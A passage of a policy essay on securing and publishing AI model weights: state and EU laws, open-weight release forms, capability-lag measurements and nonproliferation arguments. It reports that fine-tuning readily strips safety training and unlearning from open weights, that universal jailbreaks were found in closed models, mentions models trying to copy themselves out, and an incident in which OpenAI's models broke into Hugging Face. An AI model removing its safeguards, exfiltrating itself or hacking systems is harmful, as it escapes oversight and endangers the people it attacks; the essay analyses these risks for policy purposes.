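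| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same companies | Much the same plan | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and the buildings and machines that house it | 5 days for a theft of weights, under the code | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

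SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't set a security level, so a company could comply fully by promising something close to RAND's SL2 and keeping that promise. A company that promised SL4 and delivered SL3 would face greater legal risk despite its better security, because the state's attorney general can sue a developer that doesn't follow its published plan. This gives companies some reason to promise less. They can also redact details to protect their security, as Anthropic did with the caveats in its August report, as long as they keep the full version.

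The law's definition of a reportable incident covers theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. An intelligence service could steal the weights and use them quietly for years, and the developer wouldn't have to tell California under this definition. Governments can hardly judge how often theft happens if developers don't have to report it.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. They also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

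The European rules go furthest. The AI Act requires only an "adequate level" of cybersecurity, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. Developers that sign the code must state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, roughly the attackers at RAND's SL3. The code lists measures such as a register of every place where the weights are stored, strong encryption, checks on people with access, and safeguards against models that try to copy themselves out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, but it must still meet the Act's requirement in some other way if it sells a covered model in Europe.

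A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe, compared with up to $1 million for a single violation in California. The European Commission has only been able to impose these fines since August 2026, so nobody knows yet how strictly it will interpret "adequate".

Like the Diffusion Rule, the European code exempts models that are less capable than one whose weights are already public. Kimi K3's release will therefore have freed some developers from the code's security commitment. The exemption is sensible for a model that is worse than Kimi K3 at everything, but harder to apply to one that is worse at programming and better at biology, because the code refers to a model's capabilities without explaining how to combine them into an overall comparison. The commitment also ends when a developer publishes its own weights.

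No federal law sets a general duty to secure model weights. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release. A developer that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day, which would matter much more to a large company than California's fine. The department could also demand the model's weights, which would let it test the model without the developer's filters. But this would create another copy outside the developer's control, and the department would have to protect it at least as well as the developer protects its own.

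According to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Representative Nate Moran, a Texas Republican, has introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act that defines the models it covers by what they can do. That would avoid missing capable models such as Kimi K3, which may fall below a limit of 10²⁶ operations, but someone would have to test each model to find out whether the law applies to it. The bill also deals with preemption, the extent to which federal law overrides state law, which Congress could use to replace the duties in California and New York with weaker ones. Any of these bills, including the Remote Access Security Act, that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

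## What remains after weights are published

The security laws in California, New York and Europe protect weights that a developer wants to keep private. A developer that publishes its weights can't get that protection back, because anyone who downloads them has a perfect copy and can copy it again without permission. If 10,000 people download a model and the developer later persuades 99.9% of them to delete it, ten people still have it, and any of them can put it back online.

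The developer also permanently loses the controls that come with inference-only access, as the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes. The developer can publish a better version, but nobody has to switch. Honest users often like this. For example, a hospital that has tested its software with one version can keep that version for years. But people who misuse a model can also keep the version with the weakest safeguards.

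After weights are published, the developer gets no logs from copies that other people run. This almost certainly makes counts of misuse less complete for open-weight models than for closed ones, so the counts are hard to compare.

### Four forms of release

| Form | Who gets the weights | Example | Can the developer change its mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone, at once | Kimi K3 | No |
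| Gated download | Applicants the developer approves | Meta's first Llama | Only until somebody leaks the file |
| Delayed release | Anyone, after a period of limited access | GLM-5.3 | Until the release date |
| Release of a smaller model | Anyone, but the best model stays closed | OpenAI's gpt-oss | Only about the best model |

None of these is necessarily open source. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) uses that term to mean that the training data and code are published as well, so that others can study or repeat the training. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires.

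On 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Two weeks is long enough for partners to find many flaws, but not for everyone else to install the fixes. Z.ai acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control the model once the weights were released.

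In 2019, OpenAI published its GPT-2 language model in four sizes over nine months, looking for misuse before each new release. A developer that staggers releases this way can still withhold the remaining models if it sees something alarming, but it learns only about the models it has already released.

Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tested the worst case by training the larger of the two models to be as capable as it could make it in biology and hacking. The result still did worse than the company's closed o3 model, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. This is a sensible test for any open release because it measures what people could make from the weights, not just the model the developer publishes. But it only sets a lower limit on the danger, since outsiders may later find better training methods.

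### Taking down the file

Most people download weights from a few websites, which can remove them. In August 2024 the start-up Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a very popular image model. The same weights were soon available on the site again under another account, labelled as a mirror.

In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the image-model sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people. People had used many of these models to make sexual images of women without their consent. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Meta's takedown notices had also failed to stop people from sharing Llama after it leaked.

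Takedowns might hinder casual users of a frontier model a bit more, because the file is much larger. Kimi K3's 1.56 TB takes about 35 hours to download over a 100-megabit home connection, and few volunteers could afford to serve it to thousands of people. A company or government could still get the model easily.

### Cloud companies and chips

Restricting a developer's own service doesn't stop other companies from hosting its model. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. At about the same time, Microsoft and Amazon started offering DeepSeek's R1 model on their clouds, where customers could use it without sending anything to DeepSeek.

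A government could also put pressure on cloud companies. This would affect many people, because most customers want a model that someone else has set up and maintains. The cloud company can keep logs and ban users, so a hosted open-weight model can have some of the controls of a closed one. But a customer can rent a bare server and load the weights privately, and the cloud company generally can't tell which model is running. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) discusses the US rule of November 2026, which restricts China's access to advanced computing power regardless of which model a customer wants to run.

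Limits on chips also still work after weights are published. They cap the number of copies that people can run at once, but can't realistically reduce it to zero.

### Safeguards that stay in the file

A developer can't make downloaders use its filters, so any protection meant to last has to be in the weights. Refusal training changes the weights, but people can easily undo it. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, found that GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant to manipulative prompts than other Chinese open-weight models. It added that people can get around the safeguards of any open-weight model they host themselves.

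Some developers hardly use refusals in the first place. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks it was given by the non-profit SaferAI. AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Tamper-resistant training tries to make safeguards harder to undo. Tamirisa and colleagues published the best-known version, called TAR, in 2024. During training, their program repeatedly simulates someone retraining the model on harmful material. It then adjusts the original weights so that the simulated attacker gains less. In outline, it looks for weights that minimise

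harmful ability after simulated tampering + *λ* × loss of ordinary ability

where *λ* sets how much the developer cares about keeping the model useful. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that the safeguards in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model withstood attacks of up to 5,000 training steps.

Later in 2024, Qi and colleagues repeated the tests and found that small changes to an attack, sometimes just a different random seed, could defeat the protection. In 2025, Che and colleagues tested leading methods for making a trained model forget dangerous knowledge and found that 16 steps of further training could undo their effects. Anyone can attack published weights in private for years, so a defence that works only against the attacks its inventors simulated isn't much use.

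### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep the model from learning dangerous material to begin with. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tested this for knowledge relevant to biological weapons:

1. A program searched the training data for specialised terms and flagged documents that contained them.
2. In one version of the filter, a small language model then read the flagged documents and removed only those it judged dangerous. A stricter version removed everything the first step had flagged.
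3. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data.
4. They compared the models on dangerous biology and on general ability, and then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge.

The filtered models did little better than guessing on the dangerous questions and showed no noticeable loss of ability elsewhere. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computation. The protection withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as the other safeguards tested, which were added after pretraining.

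That is by far the best result for any safeguard of this kind, but the attack was cheap. By the six-operations rule used earlier, training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about three and a half hours on one B200, or $33 at November's rental price. An attacker would also need the right text and the expertise to use it, which may be harder to get than the computing time. Still, the experiment can't show what a well-funded group could do.

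A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody supplies in the conversation or that it finds with a search tool. The researchers therefore recommended combining filtering with other defences. An open-weight developer has fewer of those defences available, because it can't control which tools people connect to the model.

Later tests have had mixed results. A similar filter for weapons-related material, which Anthropic described in August 2025, lowered a model's score on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, much less than *Deep Ignorance* achieved. In 2026, Rathi and Radford filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents, using ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their filter became more effective as the models grew. Their largest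 filtered model would have needed about 7,000 times as much computation to match an unfiltered model's performance on medical text. But that model had only 1.8 billion parameters, and a frontier model might infer the missing facts from the science left in its training data.

Filtering training data is also poorly suited to preventing hacking, because programmers need much of the same knowledge to write secure software. The developer must also be willing to filter, and Z.ai instead gave GLM-5.3 practice at finding vulnerabilities.

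### Three months behind, or seven?

If a closed model can do something dangerous, the open-weight lag is roughly the time until anyone can download a model that does the same. AISI calls this preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix the problems those models find.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag between open-weight and closed models with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests into one score. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and counted the days since its release. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, a lag of about three months. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

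The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so it depends on when it is measured. Calculated the same way, the lag was 95 days at Kimi K3's release and 130 days at DeepSeek-R1's.

Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Epoch AI combined several security tests into one index, on which the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the closed models' scores: 157 for GPT-5.4 from March, 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Claude Mythos Preview, both from April, and 171 for the two leaders in October. They warn that some scores are based on only a few tests.

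Epoch AI's figure differs from Raschka's three months partly because Epoch AI counted back from October, although Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights in late August. The April models were four to five months old at that point.

AISI directly tested GLM-5.2, the model before GLM-5.3. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. In 2025, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap seems to be narrowing.

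A model can score misleadingly well on a public test if its training data included the questions. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. However, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and kept out of training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found that open models lag behind closed ones by longer on tests whose questions are private.

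| Measurement | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | General | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | General | 8–10 months |
| AISI, short tasks | Hacking | 4–5 months |
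| AISI, simulated network | Hacking | just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

All of these figures compare models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Google, for instance, gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October, and had presumably been using it internally before that. The lag behind the best model in existence is therefore longer than any of these figures, and only the developers know by how much. AISI points to a reason its figure overstates the lag, which is that it made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, as a determined attacker would.

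A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much damage can happen in that time. The April models brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured, and a six-month wait for a jump that large matters much more than the same wait for a small improvement.

### The letter of July 2026

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July letter that also defended distillation, makes the fullest recent case for publishing weights. By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed it, including Google, Amazon, Nvidia and, after a short delay, OpenAI. Anthropic didn't sign. The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they oppose a ban.

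The letter argues that outside researchers can examine an open-weight model and find flaws that a closed developer might miss or hide. This is true of research that needs the weights, some of which AISI does itself. But the letter's comparison with open-source software is weaker than it looks, because people at risk from a flaw in a program can protect themselves by installing the maintainers' fix. If a model helps with attacks, the victims depend on the attacker to install a fix, which the attacker has no reason to do.

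Independence from suppliers is a stronger argument. A business that runs its own copy keeps its data in-house, and no foreign government can cut off its access. Fable's 18-day disappearance in June gave companies an obvious reason to care about this. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, warns that free weights can create a different dependence, because Chinese companies give the model away and sell the products around it. A customer who relies on those products as well as the model runs that risk, but one who has the weights can at least move them to another supplier.

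Open weights also lower prices, since any cloud company can offer the model. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. According to ICLE, a law and economics think tank, Dean Ball of OpenAI argues that open weights are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. Ball also argues that a world dominated by open weights would end with the state providing AI. ICLE replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. Ball's worry about investment seems reasonable in principle, but closed developers have kept spending heavily while open-weight models followed a few months behind. People who worry that AI is developing too fast might also welcome a slowdown.

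The best security example for the letter's side is Hugging Face. Axios reports that it used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models after safeguards stopped American models from helping. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, which is also useful to defenders. But a trusted-access programme like the one for Claude Mythos could have met Hugging Face's need without anyone publishing weights.

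### Misuse so far

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update them. The Hugging Face break-in was a poor test of this argument because the models that broke in were closed, though Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) describes it as a live test. If anything, the break-in supports Nvidia's answer that such risks are not unique to open models.

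The clearest documented harm from open weights involves image models. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum in a month and judged almost 3,000 of them to be criminal images of child sexual abuse. Offenders were using open models on their own computers, where no company could detect or stop them.

The evidence for language models is thinner. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on one of Meta's Llama models. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta had no way to enforce them. In August 2026, the security firm Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The model may not have had open weights, because open-source agent software can also call a closed model.

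An experiment with GLM-5.3 gives a better idea of how much harm to expect. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how Epoch AI used the model on security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. This was a controlled experiment, but a criminal could download the same weights.

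Some weeks after the release, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the predicted disaster hadn't happened. Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached about the level of Mythos Preview, but that there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert even thought the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos itself. A surge of critical software flaws and reported hacks followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might not be the right word for the expensive work ahead.

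Lambert is probably right that publishing one strong hacking model doesn't bring down public infrastructure, because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. But a few weeks is a short time in which to judge the effects of a file that will be available forever. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 privately also leaves no record with Z.ai, so investigators may never learn which attacks it helped with.

### Washington considers a ban

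After the release of Kimi K3, some US officials suggested that they would soon restrict Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for distillation, according to Tech Policy Press. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had considered a ban and decided against it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government hadn't put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying listed entities without a licence. It describes a narrower response, including bans on government purchases and support for American open models.

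Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban. In its reply to the July letter, it instead asked for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (summarised in Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement a ban. Raschka's figures suggest that a ban would achieve little by itself. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, while China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If the United States banned only American releases, the best open-weight model worldwide would still be 93 days behind. If it banned Americans from using Chinese models, those who complied would be left with a model 177 days behind, while a hacker abroad could still use Kimi.

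An article in Just Security adds that stopping American open releases would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Another article there argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check every downloader's identity, which would end open access while doing little about misuse at home. It favours deciding model by model. An article in Tech Policy Press also opposes a ban but argues that open-weight developers should have the same duty as closed ones to reduce foreseeable risks. This seems the most sensible of these proposals, provided the duty applies before release, when the developer can still reduce the risk. Any requirement for a licence to publish weights would also have to overcome the free-speech objections.

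Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. The published weights are out of reach because published information falls outside the export rules and copies are already on computers around the world. Chips are a better chokepoint, since people need them every time they run the model and can't download more. The next model's weights are another until its developer publishes them, a decision over which American law has little power if the developer is in Beijing.

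### Europe and China

The EU already regulates the release of powerful open models. The AI Act excuses open-source developers from some paperwork, but not if their model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Kimi K3 exceeds that threshold on the earlier estimate of 1.9×10²⁵, so Moonshot would have to assess and reduce the model's risks if it supplies K3 in Europe. The European Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could close Moonshot's own service and download page, but it couldn't remove copies of the weights that others had already downloaded.

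Most people who modify the model are not held responsible as developers. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone becomes responsible as a new developer only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training computation. For Kimi K3, that would be roughly $17 million of chip time, far more than anyone needs to spend to alter its behaviour.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue that current rules are not equipped for models that nobody can recall, and want policymakers to stop treating release as a choice between fully open and fully closed. Delayed release is one option in between. When Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's release by two weeks, closed models had already been at its level for four or five months, so the delay added only about a tenth to the time defenders had. A regulator that wanted to give them much more time would have to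 require a far longer delay.

Chinese policy has mostly favoured open release. Chinese legal scholars have drafted model laws on AI that would reduce developers' liability for open-source models, but the government's AI safety framework of September 2025 warns that flaws in open models spread to the products built on them. China also has an export-control list for technology, to which it added some AI techniques in 2020, so it could restrict the release of weights if it decided they were too valuable or too dangerous to give away. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, such a restriction would lengthen the worldwide lag more than any US ban.

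## The argument for limiting copies, premise by premise

A longer lag between closed and open-weight models is worth having only if people are safer because of it. Supporters of limiting copies think they would be, and their argument has five premises:

1. Some models are dangerous if many people can run them.
2. Developers can keep the weights of those models from thieves.
3. Substitutes will not arrive soon through distillation, independent work or open release.
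4. Defenders can make good use of the time gained.
5. Keeping copies in a few hands does less harm than spreading them.

If all five premises are true, governments and developers should limit copies, but the argument may fail if even one is false. For instance, a developer could guard an extremely dangerous model perfectly and still achieve nothing if someone else put an equivalent online the next day.

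### Keeping weapons from terrorists

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang gave the best-known version of the argument in 2025, in the nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. Their main worry there is that terrorists and other rogue actors might use AI to design a virus or shut down a power grid.

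Governments already respond to this kind of danger by restricting access, rather than relying on good people to outnumber bad ones. They keep fissile material, the uranium or plutonium needed for a nuclear explosion, away from almost everyone, and they control the ingredients of nerve gas and the worst pathogens. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to treat AI similarly by tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of models that terrorists could misuse, and requiring safeguards that make models less helpful for attacks.

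The case for limiting copies is strongest where defence is slow. Developing a vaccine against a new virus takes months at best, and a power company may run the same control software for decades. An attacker needs to succeed only once. Nobody can recall published weights, so a government that waits for proof of harm will be too late to limit who has them.

They also expect rival powers to cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons, and an engineered virus would threaten China as much as the United States. In Brookings' *AI risks from non state actors*, members of an unofficial US-China dialogue explore whether the two countries could coordinate against this kind of misuse.

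So far, this shared interest hasn't stopped Chinese companies from publishing capable open-weight models. They publish most such models, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). If only the United States enforced a limit, terrorists could still get the Chinese models.

### If uranium kept getting stronger

The comparison with fissile material works fairly well for chips. Both are physical objects that inspectors can count, both have peaceful uses, and very few facilities can make them. The comparison works badly for model weights. If a thief takes 25 kg of uranium, the plant is 25 kg short, and the problem ends if the police recover it. Copying a model leaves the original in place, and the thief can make more copies before anyone seizes the first.

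Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, raises a deeper problem in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that advanced AI could make terrible attacks easier and that some people will attempt them, but distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever the best model can do at the time, while a fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, but reaching any given ability gets cheaper. Terrorism is a fixed-capability problem, because smallpox remains just as deadly when better models come out.

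Toner asks readers to imagine that building a nuclear bomb took less uranium every year. Governments could start by watching large stockpiles and enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

If we assume that the number of chips needed to train a model with a given ability falls by two thirds a year, a run that takes 21,000 B200s today would take about 260 in four years, fewer than the 333 at which the US rule of November 2026 starts to apply. By comparison, international inspectors count 25 kg of highly enriched uranium as enough for a bomb, and that figure hasn't changed in decades. If it fell at the same rate, they would be searching for about 300 grams after four years.

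Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who have worked together at Princeton, reject the nuclear comparison for a related reason. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they point out that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and could be enforced only because enriched uranium is so hard to do without. They say AI has no such physical bottleneck. That is a bit too strong for training a frontier model, which still takes thousands of chips that few factories can make, but it is about right for running one, which takes eight chips.

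Toner thinks chip controls can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but are a much more realistic way to limit who can train frontier models. Governments often don't say which of these they want. In a later interview with Rob Wiblin, Toner said there had been "very little agreement" on the goal of the US controls.

### How dangerous was Mythos?

The first premise had something like a test in 2026. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that attackers with the model would gain new ways into essentially all the software on Earth. Lambert collected these statements in October, after a model of roughly that strength, GLM-5.3, had become available to the public, and found that the chaos had so far affected only people who run large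 digital products.

People disagree partly because they treat two skills as one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes finding a weakness in a program from building an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. A list of weaknesses helps the program's maintainers at least as much as it helps attackers, while a working exploit mostly helps attackers. But developers can't easily teach a model one skill without the other. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding flaws, and the model's score on a test of building exploits more than doubled, which the company hadn't intended.

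Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, doubts that making these skills public does more harm than good. Saxe argues that defenders outnumber attackers, own more chips, and can check their software before releasing it. A skilled team of attackers could already break into any organisation it wanted, so AI adds less to that team's abilities. Saxe also notes that AI has for several years been good at tricking people into giving up passwords, and this has not transformed crime.

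This argument is good when applied to skilled attackers but weaker for everyone else. People who could never have broken into a company before have the most to gain from a model that does it for them, and they far outnumber skilled attackers. A school or a small hospital may also have no one to run the defensive version of the model.

Kapoor and Narayanan, who are among the best-known sceptics of drastic measures, have moved towards the first premise. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now find it plausible that AI agents will shift the balance towards attackers, and think there is enough evidence to act urgently.

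The evidence on biology is harder to interpret because nobody can run the most important experiment. Toner quotes OpenAI, which judged in its report on an early research agent that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, each of which gives governments another chance to intervene. Most people on either side have made few falsifiable predictions, but Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine about how such an attack might happen.

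The first premise is probably true of some models, but it is unclear which ones. A government that assumes it is true of every new release will mostly restrict models that turn out to be fine.

### Which thieves?

The second premise of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument is stronger than the security ratings suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly almost reached SL3, a level meant to stop crime syndicates, and few terrorist groups are better at hacking than those. The leading companies may therefore be close to secure enough to keep weights from terrorists, at least until AI makes amateurs much better hackers. They are a long way from keeping weights from China, because SL3 is far too low to stop a determined state.

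But the two aims are hard to separate, because a state that steals weights might publish or lose them. And every developer with an equally dangerous model has to secure its weights. If five companies hold such models and each has an independent 10% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The 10% is invented, but whatever the figure, the chance of at least one loss rises quickly with the number of companies.

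### The shortest route

Even perfect security only closes one route. A developer and its chosen partners remain the only ones with an ability until somebody else can run the model or an adequate substitute, so

exclusivity = the shortest of the times needed for theft, distillation and an open equivalent

Suppose security blocks theft for two years, a rival needs nine months to distil a good substitute, and an open-weight equivalent appears after three months. The developer then gains three months. The table shows what happens when one or two of these times change.

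| Case | Theft | Distillation | Open equivalent | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 24 months | 9 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Security twice as good | 48 months | 9 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Poor security | 1 month | 9 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| No distillation | 24 months | never | 3 months | 3 months |
| Open release nine months later | 24 months | 9 months | 12 months | 9 months |
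| No distillation, and open release nine months later | 24 months | never | 12 months | 12 months |

In this example, the developer's security has to hold for three months. Security beyond that point protects the company's business more than the public. Ending distillation adds three months only if open release is also delayed.

All of these times are assumptions. The three-month figure is close to Raschka's December measurement of the general lag, but AISI measured four to seven months for hacking. Nobody has good figures for the other two. The formula leaves out independent work at other closed companies because such work adds another holder of the ability without giving it to everyone.

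Uncertainty makes the outlook worse than the formula implies. If each of three independent routes has an even chance of opening within six months, the chance that all three stay closed is one in eight.

But the routes may not be independent. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The claim is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If open-weight developers do depend on distillation, stopping it would delay their models too, and the fourth row of the table is too pessimistic.

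The rule is most misleading about abilities that open-weight models lack. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes the newsletter Import AI, describes a test in which an AI agent has to work out a material's thermal properties using a simulator that may have the physics wrong. When the simulator was missing real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings, and open-weight models failed at every setting. Someone who needs this skill can't rely on an open-weight model, even one that matches Fable on most other tests. If open models took 18 months to acquire the skill, distillation would become the fastest route, at nine months, and stopping distillers would matter a great deal.

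The rule can also be too lenient, since an attacker may not need a copy. The Next Web reported that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Universal jailbreaks are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on many subjects. The developer of a closed model can at least fix these when it learns about them.

The third premise is therefore false if "soon" means within a year and open models are likely to pick up the ability. This doesn't refute everyone who talks about nonproliferation, because Toner has found that many of them, when pressed, want something much more modest, such as preventing China from stealing American models or delaying open releases of new abilities by a year or two. In Toner's reading, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are an exception because they want to keep these abilities from terrorists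 indefinitely.

### What can defenders do with three months?

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for what AISI calls preparation time. The idea builds on *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), in which Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argued that limiting who has AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it also blocks good uses. They urged governments to also reduce the harm that a given AI ability causes at a given level of spread.

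For hacking, Toner suggests helping power and water companies rework their security, building the best models' abilities into ordinary defensive software, and planning for recovery after a major attack. For biology, the suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing broader vaccines. Toner isn't an expert in either field and offers these as a sketch.

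The best evidence that a head start can help comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, according to *The Mythos Boomerang*. Mythos found 271 of them, while the public had no access to it. The other 152 were still at least five times the usual monthly number.

Mozilla is close to the ideal case, though, with skilled engineers and one product that updates itself. Even there, Epoch AI's experiment with GLM-5.3 exploited the delay before fixes reach users. Three months is useful for finding and fixing bugs, and it might be enough to tighten DNA screening at companies that already do some, but it is far too short to replace a power grid's control systems or develop a universal flu vaccine.

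In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan propose countering catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their favourite precedent is the response to early internet worms, which did billions of dollars of damage. Companies improved their browsers and operating systems, got better at installing fixes, and paid outsiders to report flaws, while nobody restricted access to computers. Programs that find flaws faster than any human have been free to download for years, and defenders became their main users. This kind of resilience works against any attacker, however they got their model.

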